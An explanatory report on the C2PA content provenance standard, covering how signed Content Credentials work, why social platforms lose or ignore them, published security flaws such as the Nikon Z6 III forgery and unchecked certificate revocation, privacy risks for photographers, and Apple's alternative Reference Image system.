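# The C2PA content provenance standard and why its adoption has been slow

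## What C2PA is and how a Content Credential works

C2PA is an open technical standard for attaching a signed record of origin and editing to a digital file such as a photograph, video or sound recording. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry body that writes and publishes it. A file's provenance is the record of what made it, when, and how it changed afterwards. Some camera makers and news organisations use C2PA to show where their material comes from, and OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft use it to mark media that their AI systems generate. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, reported in July that users do not see these records by default. To see them, a viewer has to install a browser extension or visit a site that displays an icon, such as LinkedIn.

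People often use three names for this technology interchangeably. C2PA is the coalition and its specification. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a community Adobe founded in 2019, promotes provenance technology and publishes free software tools, but it does not write the standard. Content Credentials is the public name for the provenance records.

### Origins and membership

C2PA grew out of two earlier projects. Adobe's CAI was building a system that would let creators claim authorship of their work and let viewers look up its history. Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC, came out of news production and attached signals to news items so that audiences could check their integrity. On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which had built secure photo capture into a smartphone, formed the coalition to merge the two sets of specifications. In its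 founding announcement, C2PA (2021) left adoption, prototypes and education to the older projects and promised online platforms a method to "preserve and read" provenance data, so the founders were already counting on platforms to carry the records. A draft specification followed in September 2021 and the first full version in January 2022, according to C2PA's *News* page.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, traces the technology to a Microsoft Research prototype for certifying authentic media, such as news reports, videos and transcripts, on their way from a trusted source to the public. Disclosure of AI generation was added later. Companies that develop generative AI also joined the coalition's steering committee: Google in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. That September, C2PA (2024) announced that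 Amazon would attach credentials to the output of its Titan image generators. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), by the US non-profit World Privacy Forum, reports that some implementers and policy analysts think C2PA's goals have shifted over time to cover more and more problems.

The new use differs from the old one in a way that matters for the design, because someone who passes off an AI-generated picture as a photograph wants the record removed, whereas a broadcaster that signs its own footage wants it to survive.

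Eleven organisations now sit on the steering committee, according to C2PA's *Membership* page: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. TikTok moved up from general membership in July 2026. Two founders have moved to lower tiers, Arm to general member and Intel to contributor. Twitter, which joined in May 2021, no longer has a seat. Steering seats are by invitation, and C2PA (2025) set the fee at $27,000. General membership costs $5,000 and contributor membership is free. Adopting the specification is voluntary, and companies can use it for free without joining the coalition.

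### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A Content Credential depends on standard cryptography, including hashes, which are short numbers computed from data. SHA-256, which C2PA supports, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing even one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file.

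A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key approved a piece of data. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the data. The check fails if the signature was made for a different document.

A public key is only a number, so a certificate ties it to a name. Companies called certificate authorities check applicants and issue the certificates. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the same kind that secure websites use. An older edition of C2PA's explainer compares the two uses, noting that an authority verified that the applicant controlled c2pa.org before issuing a certificate for that domain. Web browsers accept certificates only from authorities they recognise. C2PA validators, the programs that check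 credentials, likewise use a trust list of accepted issuers.

The coalition introduced its official trust list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024. A paper by its technical working group acknowledged that the list in use for some time afterwards was an unofficial one that the coalition maintained internally (C2PA, 2025). Issuers and products now qualify through a public conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. Under its rules, the signer of a manifest is a tool, such as a camera or an image generator, not a person or a publisher. A news organisation that wants its own name on a picture adds a separate identity statement and signs it with a second certificate.

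### One image, from generator to validator

Suppose a user asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded street. Before delivering the file, the generator writes a set of statements about it, called assertions. C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and requires two of them in every credential. One of the required assertions is a list of actions. For the flooded street, it contains the action "created" and a field that identifies the source as an AI system. The generator can also record the user's prompt as an input.

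The other required assertion is the hard binding, a hash that ties the record to the exact bytes of this file. The generator computes it from the image data but leaves out the space the record will occupy, because writing the hash there changes those bytes. The specification defines five kinds of hard binding to suit different file formats and devices with little memory.

Next the generator hashes each assertion, collects the hashes in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. This signature protects both the assertions, whose hashes are in the claim, and the image, whose hash is in the hard-binding assertion. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, which the generator usually stores inside the image file. If a format can't hold a manifest, as with plain text and raw camera files, the manifest can be stored in a separate file.

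The generator should also obtain a timestamp from a time-stamp authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement of the date and time, and store it with the manifest. The timestamp shows that the manifest existed at that moment. Without one, the manifest becomes invalid when its certificate expires. A timestamp keeps the credential usable after that by showing that it was signed while the certificate was still valid. A device that is offline when it signs can add the timestamp later, as long as it does so before the certificate expires.

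The user opens the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, crops it and exports the result. Cropping changes the file's bytes, so the generator's hash no longer matches. The editing program therefore checks the generator's manifest against the original file and records the outcome. It keeps that manifest and adds its own, which contains a list of edits, a hash of the cropped image and a new signature. The new manifest cites the original picture as its "parent", one of the relationships the specification defines for ingredients, its term for source material. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends adding a manifest only at significant points such as creation or export, because signing takes computing work and sometimes a call to an online service.

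The exported file does not normally contain the uncropped picture, so a recipient cannot recompute the generator's hash and has to rely on the editing program's signed record that the hash matched at the time. C2PA also concedes in its explainer that the history can have gaps. If the user had cropped the picture in a program that ignores C2PA and then exported it from one that supports the standard, the new signer would implicitly vouch for the crop with no record of it.

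Finally, someone loads the exported picture into a validator. The program finds the most recent manifest and runs the checks in the order set out in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification. It tests the signature and the timestamp, and looks for evidence that the issuer has revoked the certificate. It compares the assertions with their hashes in the claim and examines the record of the parent image. Last, it hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding. A manifest that passes these tests is valid. It also counts as trusted if the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on the trust list. A signature made with a home-made certificate can therefore be valid even though the signer is unknown. The website or app determines what the viewer sees, if anything, and may turn the result into a label such as "AI-generated".

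### What a valid credential proves

If every check succeeds, the validator has established that the certificate holder, here the maker of the editing program, signed these statements about these bytes, and that neither the statements nor the bytes have changed since. This assumes that the holder kept the private key secret and that the certificate authority properly vetted the holder.

The checks confirm that nobody has tampered with the statements, but not that the statements are correct. The manifest for the flooded street records AI generation because the generator's developers programmed it to write that statement. The validator reads the statement but does not inspect the pixels for signs of AI, so, as IPTC points out, it cannot recognise an AI-generated picture that carries no credential.

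Content Credentials do not establish that a scene is what it appears to be. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged event, and the manifest will correctly give the device and the time. A genuine photograph of a flood can circulate with a caption that names the wrong city. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that a file's recorded history can be evidence of where the file came from but cannot settle whether the content is accurate. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

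A credential is therefore more useful for some questions than for others. If a viewer trusts the company behind the image generator, the company's signed statement that an AI system created the image of the flooded street is enough to show that no camera recorded the scene. When a camera has signed a news photograph, the viewer still has more to find out, including where the photographer stood and what happened outside the frame.

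### Changing a pixel, changing a statement, deleting the manifest

If someone alters one pixel of the exported picture and leaves the manifest in place, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding, and the validator reports the mismatch. Saving the picture at a slightly lower quality breaks the match, and so does painting in a body. The mismatch doesn't show whether a change was harmless, so a person has to judge that.

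A forger might leave the picture alone and change the record instead, for example by replacing "created by AI" with "captured by a camera" in the generator's original file. The edited assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If the forger replaces that hash, the signature fails because it was made for the old claim. If the forger then signs the new claim with a different key, the signature will be mathematically valid, but the validator will treat the signer as untrusted without a certificate from an issuer on the trust list. The same checks stop a forger who alters a pixel and then updates the hard binding. To pass them all, the forger would have to obtain a trusted key or trick a trusted product into signing false statements, and researchers have found weaknesses of that sort.

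Deleting the whole manifest takes none of this effort. The picture looks the same, but the validator has no signature or hash to check, so it returns the same result as for a file that was never signed. The cryptography cannot reveal the deletion, because the signature and the hard binding were both in the manifest and nothing in the remaining image data shows that it existed. A program can also remove the manifest unintentionally by rewriting an image without copying its metadata, as many websites do on upload.

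Secure websites avoid this problem because a browser requires a certificate from every address that begins with "https" and refuses to connect or warns the user if none arrives. A validator can't tell from an ordinary image file whether it should have a manifest. IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design" and argues that many tools have legitimate reasons to remove metadata, and that forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their files. C2PA's optional remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online database and find it again through a watermark (a signal hidden in the picture) or a fingerprint (a compact description computed from the content).

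Viewers could in principle treat a missing manifest as a warning. IPTC hopes that absence will one day be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. C2PA is more cautious. Its explainer says "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust media without credentials, and adds that the coalition does not intend to create a two-tier system in which unsigned files are automatically trusted less. This caution is reasonable while so many genuine photographs have no manifest. Absence would become informative only if most genuine files had credentials and kept them, which requires every program and website between the signer and the viewer to leave the manifest in place.

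## What happens to Content Credentials on social platforms

Social platforms rarely show viewers the exact file a user uploads. Suppose the user from the earlier example posts the AI-generated picture of a flooded street with its manifest intact. The platform's servers decode the file into pixels, scale the picture to several sizes for thumbnails, phones and large screens, compress each version and save it as a new file. Videos go through a similar process so the player can switch between resolutions as the viewer's connection speed changes.

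The software that writes these copies often leaves out the metadata, including the manifest. This saves a little space in every copy and protects privacy, since a photo's metadata can reveal where the photographer lives. In *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, an October 2025 article for The Verge, Weatherbed noted that the Adobe scientist John Collomosse had acknowledged that social platforms commonly strip metadata.

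Manifests can be lost by accident, even when the publisher wants to keep them. *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Armstrong, 2025) describes how Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, followed its photographs from the camera to its website. Content Credentials frequently lost information or failed verification after the photographs passed through the broadcaster's archive or went onto the web. Content delivery networks, the servers that store copies of web pages and pictures close to viewers, often stripped the credentials, especially when resizing pictures. The broadcaster built a tool to sign pictures again as they leave the archive, and it added a link to the signed record on the first images it published with credentials.

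Resizing and compression break the hard binding, so copying the old manifest into the new files would not help. The platform has to sign a new manifest that cites the original, as the editing program did in the earlier example. It needs its own trusted certificate to do this, and it has to repeat the signing for every size of every upload.

A platform can read a manifest, keep it for later viewers, or show a label, and it can do any one of these without the others. It might read the manifest at upload, label the post "AI-generated" and still send viewers a file without the manifest. It might also read the manifest and show nothing. Andy Parsons, Adobe's senior director for content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A label does not prove that the platform read a manifest,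 because the uploader may have declared the use of AI or the platform's own detector may have flagged the picture.

### Promises made in 2024

Meta announced in February 2024 that it would label AI-generated images on Facebook and Instagram. According to WHYY's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook*, the company planned to rely on watermarks and metadata that it and others in the industry were developing. Other platforms followed within months, and in September Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* listed their commitments. TikTok would label AI-generated uploads that carried Content Credentials, and LinkedIn would display the credentials prominently. Google planned to tell search users whether AI tools had created or edited an image, but it was only exploring ways to pass on information about camera-captured footage on YouTube.

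These commitments were narrow. Meta's commitment covered images, as did one that Pinterest made in April 2025, and neither company said it would mark video. Most of the commitments were to read manifests and show labels. Adobe's list includes no promise to keep the manifest in the file.

### What the tests found

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes a test the newspaper ran in October 2025. It generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI as the issuer and stating that the clip was made with generative AI. It then posted the clip to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube with the default settings. None of them kept the credential or gave users another way to see it. Only YouTube added a notice, which viewers had to click on the video's description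 to find. The notice said "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

This test measured whether platforms kept the manifest and whether they showed a label, but it could not show whether they had read the manifest before discarding it. One clip is also too few to estimate a success rate, and Meta and Pinterest had never promised to label video. Still, the loss of the manifest is hard to dismiss, because none of the eight platforms kept it, even though the file had a working credential when it left OpenAI.

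As a user, Weatherbed likewise found no AI label on any of the Sora videos she had seen reposted to X, Instagram and TikTok. One TikTok clip, which appeared to show a man catching a baby that had fallen from a window, had almost two million views and what looked like a blurred-out Sora watermark. Commenters were arguing over whether it was real.

Indicator ran a larger test in its first audit, also in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, which suggests that it was using its internal records rather than the metadata in uploaded files.

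For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. The results varied with the AI tool, the device used for the upload and the platform. IPTC then inferred from the results which metadata each platform seemed to recognise. Google and OpenAI used a C2PA manifest to state that a file was AI-generated. Meta AI, Meta's chatbot and image generator, used IPTC's Digital Source Type field, which is unsigned metadata.

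| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Metadata it seemed to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's manifests, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's manifests and the IPTC field, but not Google's manifests |
| YouTube | About half | OpenAI's manifests, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA manifests |

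LinkedIn missed the files from Meta, and Pinterest missed those from Google. If the sample was split about evenly among Google, Meta and OpenAI, those misses alone would give each platform a score of about 67%. Pinterest could handle OpenAI's manifests but not Google's because the two companies used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Google's version used more complex statements.

Both audits measured only whether a label appeared, not whether the manifest survived. Meta's files had no manifest to read, so a missing label on one of them is not a failure to support C2PA.

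Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October, but the two samples are not strictly comparable. The October sample included output from TikTok's own tool, while the March sample used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google had also begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently between the audits. A platform could therefore have scored higher in March without changing its own software.

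### Why platforms lose or ignore the record

Mismatched metadata explains much of the shortfall in March. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both the manifest and the ordinary metadata field, so that a platform that checks only one will still find it. This would be an easy fix for labels, but it would not have changed the result of The Washington Post's test, in which every platform removed the manifest.

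Another explanation is that C2PA is voluntary, which allowed Instagram's poor result but does not explain why LinkedIn did better. A company can sit on the coalition's steering committee without using the standard throughout its own products, as Meta did with Meta AI. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". But all five platforms were operating under voluntary commitments, and the share LinkedIn labelled was more than four times Instagram's.

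Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of a company that detects deepfakes, concluded from the first audit that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said after the second that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. Both men work for organisations with a stake in the subject, but one finding from October strongly supports them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools, even though each controlled both the generator and the platform and so did not need a competitor's cooperation to make the label work.

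Industry representatives mostly asked for time. Google told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were one part of its strategy and that "adoption will take time". Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's executive chair, said the industry had to keep "evolving our approaches" to make this kind of transparency possible and effective. Parsons conceded to Indicator that display was "inconsistent" but expected more platforms to show the data in the coming months, a forecast that the higher scores in March give some support. None of them named a specific technical obstacle, although Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidelines for synthetic media, had asked companies to identify such obstacles so that others could help solve them.

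Platforms also have reason to be wary of showing labels, because Meta's first attempt went badly. In May 2024 it began putting "Made with AI" on posts whose metadata indicated AI use, and photographers protested. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported that many of Adobe Photoshop's tools triggered the label even when AI had left 99% or more of the picture untouched. Meta acknowledges in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* that the label surprised many creators who had made only minor AI edits.

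In July Meta changed the label from "Made with AI" to "AI info". This did not fix the problem, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), because the same images still received the label. Meta revised its approach again that September. The metadata in these cases may have been accurate, since someone had used an AI tool and the software had recorded it. Meta's mistake was to reduce that record to "Made with AI", which most people would take to mean that AI had made the whole picture. A platform could use the manifest's list of edits to distinguish a retouched photograph from a generated image.

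Similar complaints returned in September 2026. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, said that Instagram put its AI label on photos after users removed the background with the design program Canva, while AI-generated images went unlabelled. The cause was unclear. Because the complaints came from individual users, they don't provide an error rate to compare with Indicator's figures.

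The 2024 backlash plausibly made Meta and its competitors more cautious, but this is an inference. Meta told The Verge in October 2025 only that it was still implementing C2PA and evaluating its approach to labels. Fear of mislabelling also cannot explain why platforms discard the manifest, since a platform could keep it without displaying a label. Platforms more likely discard it because keeping it takes more work than labelling and benefits fewer viewers. A platform can produce a label by reading the file once, at upload, but to keep the manifest it has to sign every copy, and few viewers would ever check it.

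### Changes in the second half of 2026

When TikTok joined the steering committee in July, C2PA announced that the platform had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. The total combines labels from Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations, so we can't tell from it how many came from a manifest. It also leaves out the AI-generated items that TikTok missed, and without a count of those, nobody can calculate what share TikTok labels. Meta's published figures have a similar gap, since they count labelled posts only when users have seen or clicked on the label, as Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains.

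X, which left Adobe's CAI after Elon Musk bought the company, presented a different approach in November. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a trial in which an automated system flags posts and explains how their creators seem to have used AI. Creators can dispute a label, and X hopes to use their feedback to train the system. Such a system could flag a file that has lost its manifest, but it produces an estimate rather than a signed statement. Hutchinson also warned that false positives could annoy creators.

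Meta made the largest change, on 2 December. Until then it had required users to label realistic AI-generated video and audio but not images, a gap Instagram's rules already had in June 2024. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called on the company to do more about deceptive AI content, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. Meta first tested an optional "AI creator" label for accounts. The December rules require labels on photorealistic images too, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). If Meta detects a post that lacks a required label, it can stop recommending the post to people who do not follow the account, and after repeated violations it can stop recommending the whole account. Cartoons, other clearly stylised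 work and minimal AI edits are exempt, and adding the label does not itself reduce a post's reach.

The policy gives creators a reason to be honest, but it depends on detection. Meta may warn users before publication if their file contains signs of AI use, and a manifest could be one such sign. A deceptive uploader can remove the metadata first and will face no penalty unless Meta recognises the picture by other means. Meta concedes that it cannot label everything. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubted that the company would enforce the rules effectively because its existing moderation had missed so much realistic AI material.

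Wrongly labeling a photograph as AI content also does more harm now. When Meta made this mistake in 2024, the photographer got an unwanted label. Under the new rules, the same mistake can reduce how many people see the photograph. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), and it lets creators request a review.

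Instagram has also introduced a label for genuine photographs. Lacsina reported in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that "Captured with a camera" will appear on photos and videos that Instagram can verify came from a camera, even if the user has cropped or brightened them. Instagram could base this check on Content Credentials that a camera signs at the moment of capture. If it does, the label will be only as reliable as the camera's signature.

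## Can the signatures be trusted? Cameras, certificates and checking tools

C2PA's founders set out to certify genuine media, and a camera can do this by signing each photograph as it takes it. For this to be reliable, the camera must sign only what its sensor captured, and validators must reject the certificate of a camera that someone has tricked into signing anything else. In 2025 a Nikon camera signed material its sensor had not captured, and widely used validators did not reject its certificate.

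### A slow and uneven rollout

At Adobe's MAX conference in October 2022, Nikon exhibited a sample camera that could record provenance, but customers did not get the feature until August 2025. Z System User's *Where's the Beef?* (2024), a commentary on Nikon's cameras, complained that the company kept using the conference to announce things that did not yet exist, and that it had let the Paris Olympics pass without releasing the feature to professionals.

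Camera makers also differ in how they give customers the ability to sign. Leica builds a dedicated chip into the camera, so anyone who buys a supported model can sign, as The Phoblographer explained. Nikon's customers had to request a certificate through its cloud service and load it onto the camera. Sony requires a licence. From 2023 it offered its system only to news organisations, first in field trials and later for everyday reporting and international sporting events.

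Sony opened the system to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, Stout reported in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The licence costs $24.99 a year and works on ten models. Photographers can then publish a web report that gives the time of capture and a summary of edits, although the free plan includes only one credit a month. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and covering two cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II. Fujifilm and Panasonic have backed the standard, but Stout reported that neither had released a system.

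Phones could bring signing to many more people, but Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, attached a C2PA credential only to pictures the user had edited with AI. Google took the approach C2PA's founders had in mind and built the standard into the camera of its Pixel 10 phones.

PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, published in June 2025 before the Pixel 10 came out, was pessimistic about adoption. The photography site had spent two weeks with a new browser extension that displays credentials and found it mostly useless because almost no photographs online had any. It blamed the CAI and its members for turning their attention to marking AI images, arguing that it is much easier to prove a photograph is real than to prove one is fake. It had also asked every camera manufacturer about the delay. Many were waiting for news publishers to adopt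 the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

The test could not distinguish photographs that no camera had signed from those that had lost their manifests on upload, so platforms may deserve some of the blame that PetaPixel put on the CAI. PetaPixel's account of the standoff is more convincing because it came from the manufacturers. Canon and Sony have since acted, but Canon only for news organisations and Sony only for paying photographers.

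C2PA appeals to newsrooms because it helps them defend real footage against claims that it is fake. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"; Kodera, 2026) describes this change of purpose in a column about a provenance summit in Tokyo, where one of the subjects was the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster. Japanese broadcasters cannot carry the credentials in their broadcast signal, so television viewers there have no manifest to check, even if the camera signed the footage.

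### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Horshack combined image data from two cameras, one of which did not support C2PA, and produced a photograph that passed authentication. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service.

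Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signature was mathematically valid and the certificate was real, so there were no grounds for a validator to reject the file. The fault was that the camera had signed an AI-generated image.

After Nikon suspended the service, cameras that already held a certificate could go on signing pictures as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud. Nikon therefore had to revoke the certificates, declaring them invalid before they expired. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email in which Nikon told registered users that certificates issued between the launch and the suspension "will be invalidated". Nikon added that the credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance, which also affected customers who had used the feature honestly.

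PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported on 22 September that the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. The forged pictures still passed unless Horshack forced the check. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of c2patool, a free validator, to turn the check on by default.

Nikon had still not restored its service by December 2026. The company learned of the flaw quickly because a customer found and published it, but someone who wanted to pass off forgeries would have kept it secret. Other manufacturers' devices are also at risk. Researchers reported in August 2026 that a compromised Android phone could sign synthetic images as camera photographs.

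### A security analysis of the whole system

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) is the most thorough criticism of C2PA so far. Nine of its eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one, Edward Zieglar, works at the US National Security Agency (NSA). They analysed version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme. Besides testing products, they built a formal model of the core protocols and searched it for ways an attacker could interfere.

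They judged the system against five goals. C2PA claims two of these: a validator should detect tampering with the signed statements and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three that they consider essential. The signer and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators using the same specification and trust lists should agree with one another, and a validator should detect a change to any part of the file. In a shorter account for policymakers, Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five.

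The failure to check for revocation is the most serious problem, because it undermines all five goals. If someone steals a signing key, or tricks a camera as Horshack did, revoking the certificate is the main defence against further forgeries. Yet the specification makes the check optional, and the only online method it permits is one in which the validator queries the issuer about a particular certificate. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, since such a query can reveal to the issuer that somebody is examining a picture from a particular device. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, which the specification forbids, would protect privacy better, because a validator could consult it without revealing which certificate it was checking.

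Researchers tested Horshack's forgery on two validators that had passed through the conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Their paper dates the revocation to November 2025, but September is more likely, because Nikon announced the revocation that month and PetaPixel had already found that the pictures failed a forced check.

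Timestamps have a different weakness. A timestamp covers the manifest's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so someone can replace it and the validator will show the new date without a warning. The replacement doesn't change the picture or the signer's name, but it matters when the question is who published a photograph first, or whether a document existed before a certain day. One proposed fix is to put a signed timestamp among the assertions, where the main signature would protect it.

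C2PA lets the signer leave part of a file unprotected by excluding a range of bytes from the hard binding, partly so that a photographer can later delete the location without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position in this excluded range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a signed photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without flagging the change. For a news photograph, this could be worse than a retouched pixel, because a genuine picture of a flood with the wrong coordinates can mislead people about where the flood happened.

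Credentials can also fail validation when nobody has changed the file. An image from a pilot scheme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later. Expired certificates are part of the reason. A timestamp should prevent this, but only if the signer adds one and the validator handles it correctly. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts a year is of limited use to them.

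The conformance programme was not set up to look for these faults. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it certified products largely on their makers' statements, without examining source code or testing how the products behaved, and that it set no security requirements for validators. Buyers therefore can't assume that a product on the conforming list has been independently tested.

The paper concludes that C2PA meets none of its five goals, but three of those goals are the paper's own. It also accepts that the underlying cryptography is well tested. If nobody has compromised the signer, a validator will detect a changed pixel or an edited assertion. The two goals that C2PA does claim fail when an attacker has a working key or a camera that can be fooled. A forger with a strong motive will look for one of these, so the paper advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures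 or legal evidence.

Google adopted some of the authors' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the specification, published in January 2026. But the main weaknesses remained, and the authors found that version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of their concerns.

### Official encouragement to adopt

The NSA's *Strengthening Multimedia Integrity in the Generative AI Era* (2025), written with the Australian, Canadian and British cyber security agencies, acknowledged that new standards take time to implement securely. It argued that this should not deter organisations from "preparing and getting started now" with Content Credentials, especially for common uses. The agencies thought credentials could help protect senior officials from impersonation, and expected the specification to become an international standard soon. It had still not become one fifteen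 months later, when Golaszewski and colleagues published their analysis.

Zieglar's part in that analysis does not mean that the NSA has changed its position. The guidance left the details of secure implementation out of scope, while Golaszewski and colleagues focused almost entirely on them, so an organisation can follow both documents by learning to sign its material and keep the manifests intact, without yet treating a valid signature as proof in a dispute. The two are harder to reconcile on impersonation. A faked video of a chief executive ordering a payment is a high-stakes case in which a validator that accepts a revoked certificate could do real damage.

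### When a signature exposes the photographer

A record that proves where a picture came from can also help someone find the person who took it, which is especially dangerous for people who film police violence or pass documents to reporters. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) traces the problem to the type of certificate that C2PA uses. The company that issued a certificate to a device or user can always recognise it later. Giving the camera a new certificate for every picture would make it harder for strangers to connect the pictures, but the issuer could still connect them. Adding a more private kind of credential doesn't help either, because the manifest still needs the ordinary signature.

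The World Privacy Forum treats C2PA metadata as a new source of data that others can store and use. Its review covers connections with outside databases, digital wallets and identity systems. WITNESS, a human-rights group that helps people document abuses on video, has raised similar concerns from within the C2PA process, where its representative Sam Gregory worked on the assessment of possible harms that accompanies the specification. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, writes that people in this field have long worried about tying trust in an image to the identity of its maker.

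C2PA replies that signing is optional. C2PA (2025) describes adoption as "opt-in" and lists privacy and human rights among its design requirements. Creators can also decide how much information to include. C2PA also points to redaction, which lets a photographer or editor remove sensitive details such as a location before publishing.

Redaction can remove the location but leaves the certificate in place. It also relies on unprotected bytes, which let a photographer delete a GPS position but also let a forger change it. Golaszewski and colleagues propose handling redaction with additional signatures instead. The argument that signing is optional works only while people are willing to believe unsigned pictures. The NSA and its partners advised readers not to trust a file less because it lacks a credential, but they also warned that large-scale adoption might lead the public to do so. A witness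 who switched off signing for safety would then be less likely to be believed.

### Apple builds its own system

Apple (2026) announced a different approach in September 2026 with Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro models that does not use C2PA. The camera's sensor signs the picture with a key that it generated in the factory and never releases. In this mode the sensor outputs its raw readings without adjusting colour, tone or anything else. A security chip in the phone adds a second signature that covers details such as zoom and exposure.

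The phone also establishes the earliest and latest times a picture could have been taken. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that the phone collects a signed timestamp about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest one. The camera includes this timestamp in the signed data, which shows that the picture is no older than the timestamp. The phone requests another timestamp after the capture, which shows that the picture existed by then.

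The result is a "digital negative" that stays on the phone until the photographer needs to prove something. The phone then sends it to Apple's servers, which check both signatures, turn the raw readings into a viewable picture and sign it. The photographer can still edit the normal version of the photograph. A viewer who doubts that version can compare it with the signed picture, which still shows anything the photographer removed.

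Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so the public cannot use it to identify the photographer or to connect two pictures from one phone. Apple can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor. It also uses an AI model to check for readings its sensors should not be able to produce. Gregory considers this the most reliable method of capture so far, and particularly credits Apple for letting people trust a picture without knowing who took it.

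Apple (2026) criticised C2PA for attaching metadata after capture and for relying on every program in the editing chain. The second criticism is fair, because the recipient of the cropped flood picture in the earlier example had to trust the editing program's record that the original was intact. The first is less fair to Sony, whose cameras sign at the moment of capture. But Apple's system does sign image data at an earlier stage. Horshack's trick worked because the Z6 III accepted image data from elsewhere and then signed it, and a signature made inside the sensor would not have covered that data.

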